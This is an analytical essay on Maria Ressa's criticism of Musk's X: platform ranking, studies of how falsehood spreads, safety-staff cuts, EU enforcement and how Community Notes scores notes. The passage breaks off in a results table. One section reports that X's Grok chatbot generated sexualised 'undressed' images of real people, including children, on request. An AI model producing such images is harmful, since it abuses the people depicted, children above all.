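# Maria Ressa's criticism of Elon Musk's X and the retreat from trust and safety

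## Ressa's case against the platforms before Musk bought Twitter

Maria Ressa is a Philippine-American journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov. She covered Southeast Asia for CNN for nearly two decades, often reporting on terrorist networks, and then ran the news division of ABS-CBN, at the time the largest Philippine broadcaster. In 2012 she and three other women founded Rappler, a Manila news site that began with a staff of 12. Rappler reported closely on the drug war of Rodrigo Duterte, president from 2016 to 2022, and his government brought many charges against her. Since late 2022 she has also criticised how Elon Musk runs Twitter (X since July 2023), the industry's cuts to safety staff, and Meta's decision in January 2025 to end outside fact-checking in the United States. She developed her argument before any of these events, in the Philippines,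 and it was mostly about Facebook.

### What safety staff and fact-checkers do

Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff, rules and tools with which a platform limits abuse, fraud, manipulation and other harm to its users. The most visible part is content moderation, which means removing, labelling or restricting particular posts or accounts. In a 2024 conference talk transcribed by the US journalism institute Poynter (2024), Ressa said that she and her colleagues gave TikTok and YouTube lists of thousands of suspected disinformation sources during the 2022 Philippine election, and that TikTok took down 98 per cent within 36 hours. Other safety measures do not act on posts. Around the 2020 US election, she said in the same talk, Facebook made administrators approve each new member of a group, which made it harder for groups to grow very fast.

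Fact-checkers usually work outside the platform. They pick a claim in circulation, look for evidence and publish a rating. Under Meta's third-party fact-checking programme, which began in 2016, the company pays outside organisations, including Rappler, for these ratings. Meta then labels the posts and cuts their reach, which is the number of people its ranking system shows them to. The fact-checkers don't delete posts. They check misinformation, which is any falsehood people spread, including disinformation, which is spread on purpose.

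### From typhoon rescue to fake accounts

Ressa was enthusiastic about the platforms at first. In 2013 Rappler's civic arm ran a disaster platform, Project Agos, with the government's Office of Civil Defense in the Philippines, which gets about twenty typhoons a year. All the news groups used one hashtag, and location data from Twitter helped rescuers reach people. Phil Chetwynd of the news agency AFP visited her newsroom at about that time. On stage with her in 2024, he recalled going home and telling his team he had seen the future.

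Others had begun using the same tools to deceive people. Rappler's *Propaganda war*, the first part of an October 2016 series, describes a Twitter campaign that the site had exposed two years earlier. Bots, programs that post automatically, replied to anyone who used a telephone company's promotional hashtag with messages meant to raise doubts, and the promotion collapsed. By 2016 such methods had spread to politics and Facebook. After a bombing in Davao City that September, pages supporting Duterte recirculated a March Rappler story about a man caught with a bomb at a checkpoint, as if it had just happened. The story was accurate but its timing was misleading, and it stayed in Rappler's top ten for more than 48 hours.

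Ressa presented abroad what Rappler had found about 26 Facebook accounts. *How investigating a set of Facebook accounts revealed a coordinated effort*, by Rappler researchers Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza, describes the method. An investment analyst sent Rappler a list of accounts he found suspicious. The researchers checked the profiles' claims and found that ABS-CBN had no such employee as the woman who called herself a software analyst there. Reverse image searches traced several profile pictures to celebrities. Each account had fewer than 50 friends, which is odd in the Philippines, where people use Facebook to keep up with relatives abroad, and each belonged to more groups than it had friends. The accounts promoted the same few websites, and two of them posted one article on the same day with identical captions, including the punctuation. Rappler concluded that these were sock puppets,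 invented people serving one campaign. The accounts denied the abuses of the Marcos dictatorship and attacked the rivals of the dictator's son, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who was running for vice-president.

Rappler reported that the 26 accounts extended to a network that "influences at least 3 million other accounts", but the three million are better understood as the accounts' potential audience. One of the 26 belonged to over a hundred groups with a combined membership above 2.3 million. That total counts people more than once if they belong to several of the groups, and it includes people who never saw a post. By September 2016, Facebook users had shared material from one of the promoted websites 11,900 times, thanks in part to the sock puppets, which is a firmer and much smaller number. Still, the 26 fake accounts had gained access to an audience of millions at almost no cost, and Facebook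 did eventually remove them.

Ressa had taken the data to Facebook before publication. She later wrote that the company stonewalled, then asked for the data again after Donald Trump won the US election that November. Once the story on the fake accounts was out, she told a Philippine Senate hearing, she received an average of 90 hate messages an hour by her own count for October 2016, according to the Inquirer's *Rappler links Duterte 2016 campaign to certain fake news*. She interpreted the attacks through her earlier work on al-Qaeda. She told the New Statesman (2022) that she had used network analysis to follow the group's ideology as it spread from group to group, and that she now saw politics spreading in the same way.

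### From ranking to democracy

Ressa argues that platforms have replaced newsrooms in deciding what large numbers of people learn. Their ranking systems ignore whether posts are true and favour whatever will hold a user's attention, because the companies sell attention. The longer people scroll, the more advertising they see and the more data they leave behind, which the platforms use to select the next posts more precisely. Ressa calls this business surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's term. She said in PBS's *Maria Ressa* (2022) that lies mixed with anger and hate hold attention best. The ranking systems therefore increase the reach of liars and reduce that of reporters.

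The rest of Ressa's argument is political, and she has repeated it for years in nearly the same words. She says that there is no truth without facts and no trust without truth, and that people who lack all three have no shared reality, and therefore no rule of law or working democracy. She calls what is at stake "information integrity", meaning that people can find accurate information and tell it from falsehood.

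The sequence is a list of things democracy needs, and it is hard to dispute. But it doesn't specify how much falsehood is too much, and it cannot show that platforms did the damage in any particular country. Ressa does not always claim that they did it alone. When PBS asked whether online manipulation had brought Duterte to power, she called his rise a perfect storm and also pointed to a real drug problem and the appeal of strongman rule. Her claim about ranking, by contrast, is empirical, and most of what she asks of legislators depends on it.

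On 30 March 2022, forty days before the Philippine presidential election, she put those requests to the US Senate in written testimony, *The Assault on Freedom of Expression* (2022). She argued that platforms want legislators to debate content moderation because "if you're stuck there, they can make more money." Moderation deals with a post after the ranking system has begun to spread it. She urged the senators to move "upstream", to the algorithms that amplify posts and then to the collection of personal data that makes amplification profitable. She praised the European Union's Digital Services Act, then close to adoption, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce risks and to open data to researchers. She wanted Congress to reform or repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post.

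Repeal fits poorly with the rest of her argument. A company that could be sued over its users' posts would have strong reason to delete more of them, which is content moderation again. Reform aimed at amplification alone would fit much better. She also offered the senators no evidence about what the companies want people to debate, though the case for going upstream does not depend on their motives.

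Ressa's argument that moderation is the wrong debate can be reconciled with her later protests against cuts to safety staff. She expected laws to take years, and until they came somebody had to limit the damage. The same testimony describes #FactsFirstPH, an alliance for the May 2022 election in which at least 16 news groups checked claims, civil society groups and churches spread the results, researchers reported weekly on who was manipulating whom, and lawyers went to court. On this view, a platform that dismisses its safety staff without changing its ranking system removes a temporary safeguard and leaves the cause of the damage in place.

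In September 2022, less than two months before Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, Ressa presented a fuller programme in Oslo. Ressa and Muratov (2022), in *A 10-point plan to address our information crisis*, make three demands:

- End the business model of surveillance for profit, including advertising that relies on tracking people.
- Treat people everywhere equally. Companies would have to assess human rights risks in every country they expand into, employ people who know its languages and culture, and stop exempting the powerful from their rules.
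- Rebuild independent journalism, with public money and with protection for reporters under attack.

Ten specific calls follow, three to democratic governments in general, six to the European Union and one to the United Nations. None is a call for platforms to take down a category of post. On content moderation, the demand is that companies disclose how they do it.

### Do lies spread six times faster?

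Ressa nearly always cites the same study for her claim that falsehood spreads faster than fact. She told PBS that she refers to it "all the time", and in the 2024 talk she said it found that lies spread six times faster on social media. The study, *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared in *Science* in 2018 and used funding and data from Twitter.

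The researchers started from six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact. They collected English-language replies on Twitter that linked to a fact-check, found the tweet each reply was answering, and gathered all of its retweets. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets from one original tweet. They sorted about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people, into true, false and mixed according to the fact-checkers' verdicts.

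The "six times" figure, one of the study's many measurements, means that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Retweet cascades of true stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, so the comparison covers only the few that did. An easier result to interpret is that falsehoods were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true claims, after allowing for the posting account's age, activity, followers and verified status. The researchers ran the analysis with and without suspected bots and found that bots sped up true and false stories about equally. People therefore accounted for the gap, probably in part because the false stories were more novel.

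Ressa's wording goes slightly beyond this. The researchers studied falsehoods rather than lies, since they made no claim about intent. They found more surprise and disgust in replies to false stories, but they do not report more anger.

A bigger problem is that the MIT study took its stories from fact-checkers, who do not sample at random. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) reports that only 22 per cent of the narratives in its data had a single organisation checking them, while the most prominent and most easily debunked ones drew several. According to *Specious Sites* (2023), which tracked stories across unreliable news websites, fact-checks tend to appear when a story is at or past its peak. To test for selection bias, the MIT team had three students judge a separate set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined,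 and the results were nearly identical. But an automated rumour detector had picked out that set, so the true stories in both samples are mostly rumours that turned out to be right, with few ordinary news reports among them. The study therefore compares false rumours with true rumours, though Ressa often cites it as if it compared lies with journalism.

Later researchers have narrowed the result without overturning it. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people and could not tell them apart by shape. False stories had seemed to travel deeper and more broadly because their cascades were bigger. False stories were still more infectious, meaning that people pass them on more readily than true ones, as the two explained to Stanford News in *The best way to counter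 fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). They prefer to prompt people to think about accuracy before they share, whereas Ressa calls for upstream laws.

Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so the MIT researchers had to infer who had passed a story to whom. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues rebuilt more than 40,000 of the cascades under other assumptions, and the depth and breadth of the cascades changed considerably. The number of people in a cascade and the time of each retweet do not depend on these inferences, so the problem affects the six-times figure less than the study's claims about depth.

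None of this work tested a ranking algorithm. The MIT study did not compare ranked and unranked feeds, and Twitter made its ranked feed the default for all users only in 2016, near the end of the period studied. The study therefore supports Ressa's claim that false rumours spread faster than true ones because people choose to share them, but it is not evidence for her claim that platforms' ranking systems give falsehoods their advantage.

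*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for 806 American users in February 2023 with the latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The algorithm's selection contained markedly more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24), and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. This is good evidence for what Ressa says about anger, but the audit did not measure whether the tweets were false.

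In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt Twitter's ranking system from code the company published in March 2023. The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a tweet in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight (13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet, 0.5 for a like) and adds up the results. A tweet with a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 30 per cent chance of a like scores 0.285 on those two terms, the same as a tweet with chances of 2 and 3 per cent, so likely likes can make up for a lower chance of a reply. In tweets from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33 per cent of the reactions to links from low-credibility websites, against 46 per cent for links from high-credibility websites with the same total number of reactions. In Li and Gao's simulation, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened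 it. Holding a tweet back until it had enough predicted replies and quotes narrowed the gap considerably.

That is much closer to the mechanism Ressa describes, and the remedy is upstream in her sense. But Li and Gao judged tweets by the website they linked to rather than by whether the claim was true, and they tested their remedy on simulated users.

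## Twitter under Musk: the safety cuts and Ressa's objections

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed its top executives almost at once. On 4 November he laid off about half of the 7,500 staff. Employees cited in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) said the cuts eliminated entire teams, including one that worked on human rights and global conflicts and another that checked Twitter's algorithms for bias in which tweets they amplified. The second team's work resembled, on a small scale, what Ressa wants the law to require.

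Musk tweeted that he had no choice about the layoffs when the company was "losing over $4M/day", and gave no breakdown. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) put the interest on the debt that helped finance his purchase at around $1.5 billion a year. That is about $4.1 million a day, roughly the same as the loss he cited. Musk also tweeted that Twitter's commitment to content moderation "remains absolutely unchanged". Yoel Roth, then the head of safety, said the layoffs had affected front-line moderators least. He resigned within two weeks of the purchase. An employee who had kept their job told the Associated Press that supporting elections would be much harder.

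In late November 2022 Musk restored accounts that Twitter had banned, and the company stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy, under which it had suspended about 11,000 accounts. In December it dissolved the Trust and Safety Council, a group that advised it on moderation. On 6 January 2023 it dismissed at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. Wagner's unnamed sources said that staff working on misinformation policy, appeals and state media had also been cut. Ella Irwin, Roth's successor, confirmed several cuts but denied that they targeted some of the areas Wagner had listed. She said Twitter had merged teams under one leader, dropped roles that didn't handle enough "volume", and added staff for appeals. By then roughly 5,000 of Twitter's 7,500 employees had left.

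### How deep the safety cuts went

Roth told Poynter (2023) that he had led 220 people, but that a wider count, including the contractors who review posts, runs into the thousands. Asked in June 2023 what Twitter's trust and safety work now amounted to, he said: "Nonexistent." X gave a different picture when Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to demand figures. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* lists these reductions since the purchase:

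| Staff | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Trust and safety, worldwide | 30% |
| Trust and safety, Asia-Pacific | 45% |
| Moderators employed directly | 52% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 80% |
| Public policy, worldwide | 78% |
| Public policy, Australia | 100% |

If these figures are right, Roth exaggerated. Trust and safety lost a smaller share of its staff than the company as a whole, which had lost about two-thirds. But nearly all the engineers were gone, and they build the tools that find abuse and limit its spread, whereas moderators mostly judge one post at a time. X also told the regulator that, as of May 2023, it had run no tests to reduce the risk of its recommendation system amplifying hateful conduct. It had no tool designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person at once, as happened to Ressa in 2016. The median response to a user's report had slowed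 by 20 per cent for tweets and 75 per cent for direct messages.

X had also restored 6,103 banned accounts, which the regulator takes to be Australian accounts only, and had put none of them under extra scrutiny. Of these accounts, 194 had been banned for hateful conduct. Several of X's first answers were wrong or badly incomplete, and the regulator formally notified the company that it had failed to comply, though X had no obvious reason to overstate its cuts.

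### Ressa's objections and the charge of censorship

On CNN on 30 November 2022, the presenter Poppy Harlow asked Ressa whether the remedy for misinformation was more speech, as the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis had argued in a 1927 case. Ressa asked when he had said it. "That doesn't work today," she went on. "Not in the age of exponential lies." She wanted democratic governments to regulate the platforms. In the Fox News article *Nobel-winning journalist pushes for govt to censor Facebook, Twitter*, Parks (2022) called it ironic that a journalist honoured for defending press freedom would want less free speech for everyone else.

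The headline goes further than anything Parks quotes. Ressa asked for companies to be regulated and didn't name any opinion that a government should ban. But her answer to Harlow was weak, since a principle isn't wrong just because it is old. A better argument would have been that more speech is a remedy only if the correction reaches the people who saw the lie, and a ranking system that selects for attention doesn't ensure that. The MIT study partly supports her, because it found that false rumours travel faster than true ones.

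She developed that argument a week later in the PBS interview *Nobel Winner Maria Ressa on How to Stand Up to a Dictator* (2022), where she said that one has to look at the technology "separate from the content". Her example was Facebook's response to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The company gave more weight to what it called news ecosystem quality, which made outlets such as NPR, the *New York Times* and CNN more prominent without removing posts. She said Facebook ended the measure after a few weeks because it made marginally less money.

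Ressa objected to Musk himself on PBS's *Firing Line* on 9 December 2022. Asked what she wanted him to do with Twitter, she said he should understand that it was "about more than America". She said women in Iran were protesting when he began "randomly switching the principles" of the platform, and that human rights campaigners used it to reach legislators in Washington, Canada and the European Union directly. In her view, Musk saw only a libertarian question of free speech when there was a "global public sphere" to protect.

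X's staffing figures fit this objection well. The company cut trust and safety more deeply in the Asia-Pacific region than worldwide, and it had already dismissed the human rights team. Ressa was less fair about what Musk understood. Roth, who had little reason to defend him, recalled that in their first conversation Musk understood the risk of violence around Brazil's election and said he didn't want Twitter to cause any.

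At the Hay Festival in Wales in May 2024, Ressa named Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among "the largest dictators" and called for the repeal of Section 230. Her complaint is about power without accountability. In June 2024 she said she considered Zuckerberg a bigger dictator than Duterte, whose government had arrested her, partly because nobody had elected Zuckerberg.

In that June talk, to fact-checkers in Sarajevo, she also gave her clearest reply to the censorship charge. According to Poynter's transcript, she denied wanting to censor anyone and said her concern is "what gets the widest distribution". She doesn't mind if a crazy neighbour says he believes that ducks can talk, but she doesn't think he should be on the front page.

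Musk's company says much the same. In 2023 it adopted the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning that it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people. Both sides accept that a platform may limit reach. They disagree about who should decide, and Ressa's reply doesn't settle that. Some of the measures she favours don't require anyone to judge what is true. For example, requiring administrators to approve new group members slows true and false claims alike. But raising news quality requires someone to choose the outlets, and Fox News viewers may object to the three she named. Limiting reach can also suppress speech in practice, because a platform can leave a post up but show it to nobody.

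Governments are risky judges too, as Ressa knows. She told the same audience that the Philippine solicitor general had asked the Supreme Court to treat fact-checking as prior restraint, the legal term for censorship before publication. The court dismissed the case after some months. An official with power over how widely posts spread could have suppressed fact-checks without going to court.

Repealing Section 230 would still leave companies to decide what to delete, and it would press them to delete some kinds of posts more than others. Most false statements are lawful in the United States, so a platform without the shield would rarely be sued over an invented claim about vaccines that defames nobody, but it would be sued over accusations against named people. A company can't cheaply find out whether a post accusing a mayor of theft is true, so it would be safest to delete the post as soon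 as the mayor's lawyer complained. Repeal would thus endanger a kind of lawful speech that activists depend on, while leaving up much of the falsehood Ressa worries about.

### Testing her wager

In Sarajevo, Ressa said she "would wager" that the spread of lies had become "even worse" since Musk bought Twitter. To test this, researchers would have to compare how true and false claims spread before and after October 2022, but the best before-and-after evidence doesn't measure that.

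In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) measured hate speech and inauthentic accounts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. For five random five-minute periods a day, they collected English-language tweets containing any of a list of likely hate terms, mostly slurs. They then used Google's Perspective program, which scores how toxic a text is, to help discard tweets that used the words innocently. The researchers read 100 of the remaining tweets and judged 91 clearly harmful. For comparison, they collected tweets containing the common words "thing", "any" and "tell".

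Weekly hateful tweets rose by about 50 per cent after the purchase, from 2,179 to 3,246, while ordinary tweets rose by 8 per cent. Tweets with transphobic slurs increased the most, from 115 a week to 418. Racist tweets increased by 42 per cent and homophobic ones by about 30 per cent. These estimates are scaled up from a sample of about 3,000 tweets.

The reach of hate speech is harder to establish. Musk tweeted on 2 December 2022 that views of hate speech "continue to decline". Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which tracked views moderately well in 2023. Weekly likes on hateful tweets rose by 70 per cent. The paper gives the rise for ordinary tweets as 4 per cent in one place and 24 per cent in another, and its weekly totals imply 32 per cent, but all three figures are well below 70. Most of the extra likes came from the larger number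 of hateful tweets, since likes per hateful tweet rose only from 2.4 to 2.7. The rise in total likes counts against Musk's claim but does not refute it, and the likes per tweet give little sign that the platform was showing each hateful tweet to fewer people.

The study also can't show that the dismissals caused the increase. Hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over, perhaps because users expected looser rules, and the American midterm elections took place within two weeks of the takeover. The researchers decline to name a cause. They counted only overt slurs in English, the language of about 31 per cent of posts on X, so the study can't test Ressa's concern about the rest of the world.

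Musk had promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that acted together by posting the same hashtags in the same order, sharing the same posts or being active at the same times. Each method picked out about 4,000 accounts among 3.1 million, and these posted about as much after the purchase as before. The methods are imperfect, and one flagged the National Basketball Association's account. A sample of 100 random accounts from after the purchase looked more like bots than a sample from before it, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers gave more weight to active accounts.

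None of this is evidence about falsehood, because whether a post contains a slur does not determine whether it is true. The two studies of Twitter's ranking that support parts of Ressa's argument, the audit by Milli and colleagues and the reconstruction by Li and Gao, used only data from after the purchase, so they had no earlier period for comparison. There are reasons to expect that she is right, since Twitter dropped its COVID-19 rule and cut staff who worked on misinformation. But it also came to rely on Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, and this could reduce falsehood. Her claim remains a guess, and X has made it harder to check. Hickey and colleagues lost access to its data partway through their study, when the company changed its policies.

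### What the European Commission has decided

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceives users and exposes them to impersonation fraud, and that X's archive of advertisements is not transparent enough. The third breach concerned researchers' access to data, according to *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (MLex, 2026), a summary of the 181-page decision.

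The checkmark also matters to Ressa's case. Soon after the purchase, Human Rights Watch's *Musk Chaos Raises Serious Rights Concerns Over Twitter* warned that selling verification would encourage impersonation, which can be fatal for human rights defenders. Yet the Commission did not fine X for falsehoods that users posted. The Independent, a Ugandan magazine, reported that the Commission's inquiry into illegal content and information manipulation, open since December 2023, continued after the fine. In January 2026 the Commission extended that inquiry to cover more of how X manages the risks of its recommendation systems, which is the part of European enforcement closest to what Ressa means by going upstream.

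The fine is not final. In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures that X had proposed to end the infringements, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that American officials say the Digital Services Act amounts to online censorship. Parks made the same charge against Ressa, but it fits this fine badly, because X could have met all three obligations without removing any opinions. Ressa's own complaint is that the law is too slow, and in Sarajevo she said that the companies had "leapfrogged over it".

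### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress people in photographs, and it did so even when the photographs showed children. This is the clearest safety failure on X since the cuts, though it has little to do with falsehood. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. According to Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt, Musk at first joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and replied "perfect". He later said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences". X's reports to the American clearing house for such material have since contributed to some arrests, and Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, has sued a user.

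Vergnolle blames the company more than its users. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess its own risks every year, but none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, published on 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a formal investigation. The investigation was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

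This is strong evidence for Ressa's view that a platform with few safety staff will do harm, though the images came from a new product that the teams Musk dismissed in 2022 had not worked on. It also weakens her case for repealing Section 230, because people whose images Grok altered are already suing xAI with the provision in force. They argue that Section 230 does not protect xAI because the company made the pictures itself.

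### Did other companies follow Musk?

Ressa's criticism extends to the whole industry, and other platforms also cut back in 2023. That December, the American campaign group Free Press (2023) reported that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had together dropped 17 policies against hate and disinformation and laid off more than 40,000 people. That figure includes all kinds of jobs, though Free Press says many were in trust and safety. Free Press called Twitter the worst offender, and its researcher told Canadian parliamentarians that all three companies had also weakened their rules on political advertising (openparliament.ca).

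It is unclear whether Musk's example caused the other companies to retreat. Nix and Ellison's *Washington Post* report, *Following Elon Musk's lead, Big Tech is surrendering to disinformation*, attributes the retreat to him in its headline, but its opening cites mass layoffs and a legal battle over claims that the Biden administration had pressured the platforms. The Jakarta Post's *Tech giants roll back misinformation curbs ahead of 2024 polls* (2023) likewise cites cost-cutting and pressure from right-wing groups, which accused Meta and Google of suppressing speech.

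Cost-cutting could explain much of the staff loss without Musk's influence. It explains the dropped rules less well, because a company with fewer moderators can keep a rule and enforce it less often. Musk's example could have mattered more there, by showing other executives that a large platform could abandon such rules and stay in business. But the political pressure would also have encouraged them to drop the rules, and the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish its effect from Musk's.

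## Musk's claim that X can replace professional news, and Ressa's reply

In June 2024 Musk went to Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's annual festival in France, to win back companies that had stopped advertising on X. Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising group WPP, interviewed him on stage on 19 June. Musk said X was using AI to combine posts from millions of users, including experts and people at the scene, into a live news feed. The Media Leader's *How Elon Musk tried to woo back brands at Cannes* (2024) reports that he called this "the new model of news" and expected it to be mostly better than national channels. He said that press articles are often wrong and that readers see no rebuttal beside them. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Rebuffs Advertisers Who Fled X, Touts Free Speech on Platform* (2024) quotes him as saying that errors on X are "very quickly corrected".

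Musk thought conventional journalism still had a role, but a shrinking one, and did not say that X would replace journalists altogether. He had less to say when Read raised reporters' work interrogating and investigating, according to LBBOnline's *You told us to go fuck ourselves*.

Ressa spoke at the festival two days later. The trade magazine B&T quotes her as saying that Musk had predicted AI aggregation "will replace professional journalism", which overstates his claim, though the magazine seems to have condensed her words. She repeated her reply in a talk to the fact-checkers in Sarajevo on 26 June, and Poynter's transcript of that talk is the better record. She said Musk's vision relies on the wisdom of crowds, an idea she took from a book by the journalist James Surowiecki. She said such wisdom requires trust, and that X "only has two of the five" conditions for it. The only one she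 named was that people were there. In her view, social media produces a mob instead, and "a mob changes reality".

### When crowds are wise

Surowiecki, in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, published in 2004, argues that a group's combined judgement is often better than that of nearly all its members. When the finance professor Jack Treynor asked a class to guess how many beans were in a jar, the group's estimate was 871 and the true number was 850. Only one of the 56 people did better. Surowiecki gives four conditions for a wise crowd:

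- Diversity: each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts.
- Independence: people do not take their opinions from those around them.
- Decentralisation: people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- Aggregation: some mechanism turns private judgements into a collective one.

The conditions matter because they let errors cancel. Suppose 1,000 people attend a protest and five witnesses separately estimate the number at 700, 850, 1,050, 1,100 and 1,250. Each witness is off by 170 on average, but the average of their estimates is 990, off by only 10. Now suppose the first witness posts 700 and each of the others moves halfway towards it. Their estimates become 775, 875, 900 and 975, and the average of all five falls to 845. The witnesses agree more closely, but their average is much less accurate because they now share the first witness's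 error.

Surowiecki does not include trust among his conditions, and Treynor's students did not need to trust one another to guess well. He discusses distrust elsewhere in the book, as an obstacle to cooperation among self-interested people, and Ressa may have had that in mind. In B&T's account, the condition X lacks is safety measures against abuse and misinformation, which she said Musk had dismantled along with the trust and safety teams. Either trust or safety measures might help a crowd in practice, since people who fear attack may not share what they know.

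X has a diverse user base. Its roughly 550 million monthly users in 2024 held many views and lived in many countries. But no user sees a fair sample of them, because X tailors each person's feed. Ressa had told Semafor (2024) that spring, "Every time you personalize, you tear apart the public sphere."

Musk's case is strongest on decentralisation. People at an event often post before any reporter arrives, and specialists can correct a claim in their own field without waiting for a journalist to call. Rappler relied on this decentralisation when it used Twitter to locate people after typhoons.

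Posts on X are not independent, because users see what others have posted, and how many people liked it, before writing their own. A repost is a copy, so a thousand reposts of one mistaken witness add no information.

The feed also fails at aggregation because its ranking system combines predictions of how users will react and does not estimate what is true. Musk says AI will do the aggregating. A program could in principle ignore reposts and look for separate witnesses, which would be an improvement, but it would still have to distinguish users who saw an event from those repeating what someone else said.

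By this count X meets two of the four conditions, so Ressa's number is about right, though her list is not. But a crowd can be unwise without being a mob. In Sarajevo she also complained of a "cult of the amateur", which fits badly with the book she was citing. Surowiecki reports that the studio audience of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* chose the right answer 91 per cent of the time, against almost 65 per cent for the friends and relatives contestants picked for their knowledge. He concedes the comparison is not scientific, partly because the two groups did not always answer the same questions.

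The book also contains a good reply to Musk that Ressa did not use. On the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors drove down the shares of Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, by nearly 12 per cent, while the other three main contractors lost only about 3 per cent. The investors had picked the right company, but it took a presidential commission to reveal, six months later, that the rubber seals on Thiokol's rockets had let hot gas escape in the cold. A crowd can combine what its members already know, but somebody still has to do the work Read asked Musk about, which is finding out what none of them knows.

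### How Community Notes chooses what to display

Community Notes is the part of X that best fits Musk's claim about correction. Twitter began it as a pilot in January 2021, before Musk bought the company. Contributors propose short notes with sources, and other contributors rate each one helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

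The company publishes its scoring code and data. At the centre is a model that predicts each rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)*

The rater intercept adjusts for people who are generous or harsh with every note. The program infers viewpoints from past ratings by finding the numbers that best reproduce who liked which notes. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), these numbers closely track politics, with negative numbers for raters on the left and positive ones for raters on the right. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints accounts for approval that comes from being on the same side. The note intercept captures the remaining approval and serves as the note's score. X displays the note if that score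 exceeds a set threshold.

Suppose two notes each receive 20 ratings, 16 of them "helpful". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every rater has a viewpoint of −1 or +1 and an intercept of zero, and that the overall mean is 0.3.

The first note's 16 supporters are all on the left, and its 4 opponents are all on the right. To predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right, the model gives the note a viewpoint of −0.5 and an intercept of 0.2. (For the left, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, and for the right, 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.) The second note has 10 raters on each side, and 8 on each side approve. Approval is the same on both sides, so the note's viewpoint is 0 and its intercept is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, X would display only the second note, although both have 80 per cent approval.

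The real model also pulls every score towards zero, so a note with few ratings stays close to zero. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system.

This is a much better way of aggregating judgements than the feed, and it answers part of Ressa's charge, because one side cannot get a note displayed through numbers alone. But the model measures agreement between camps rather than truth, so an accurate note will probably stay hidden if one camp refuses to accept it. The notes that do appear seem to be reliable on at least one subject. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Allen and others examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and judged 97 per cent of them entirely accurate.

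### Are errors "very quickly corrected"?

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts for which users had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them, or 16.9 per cent. For each of these, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose views, likes, replies and reposts had grown similarly until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the difference between the post and its control afterwards.

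| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

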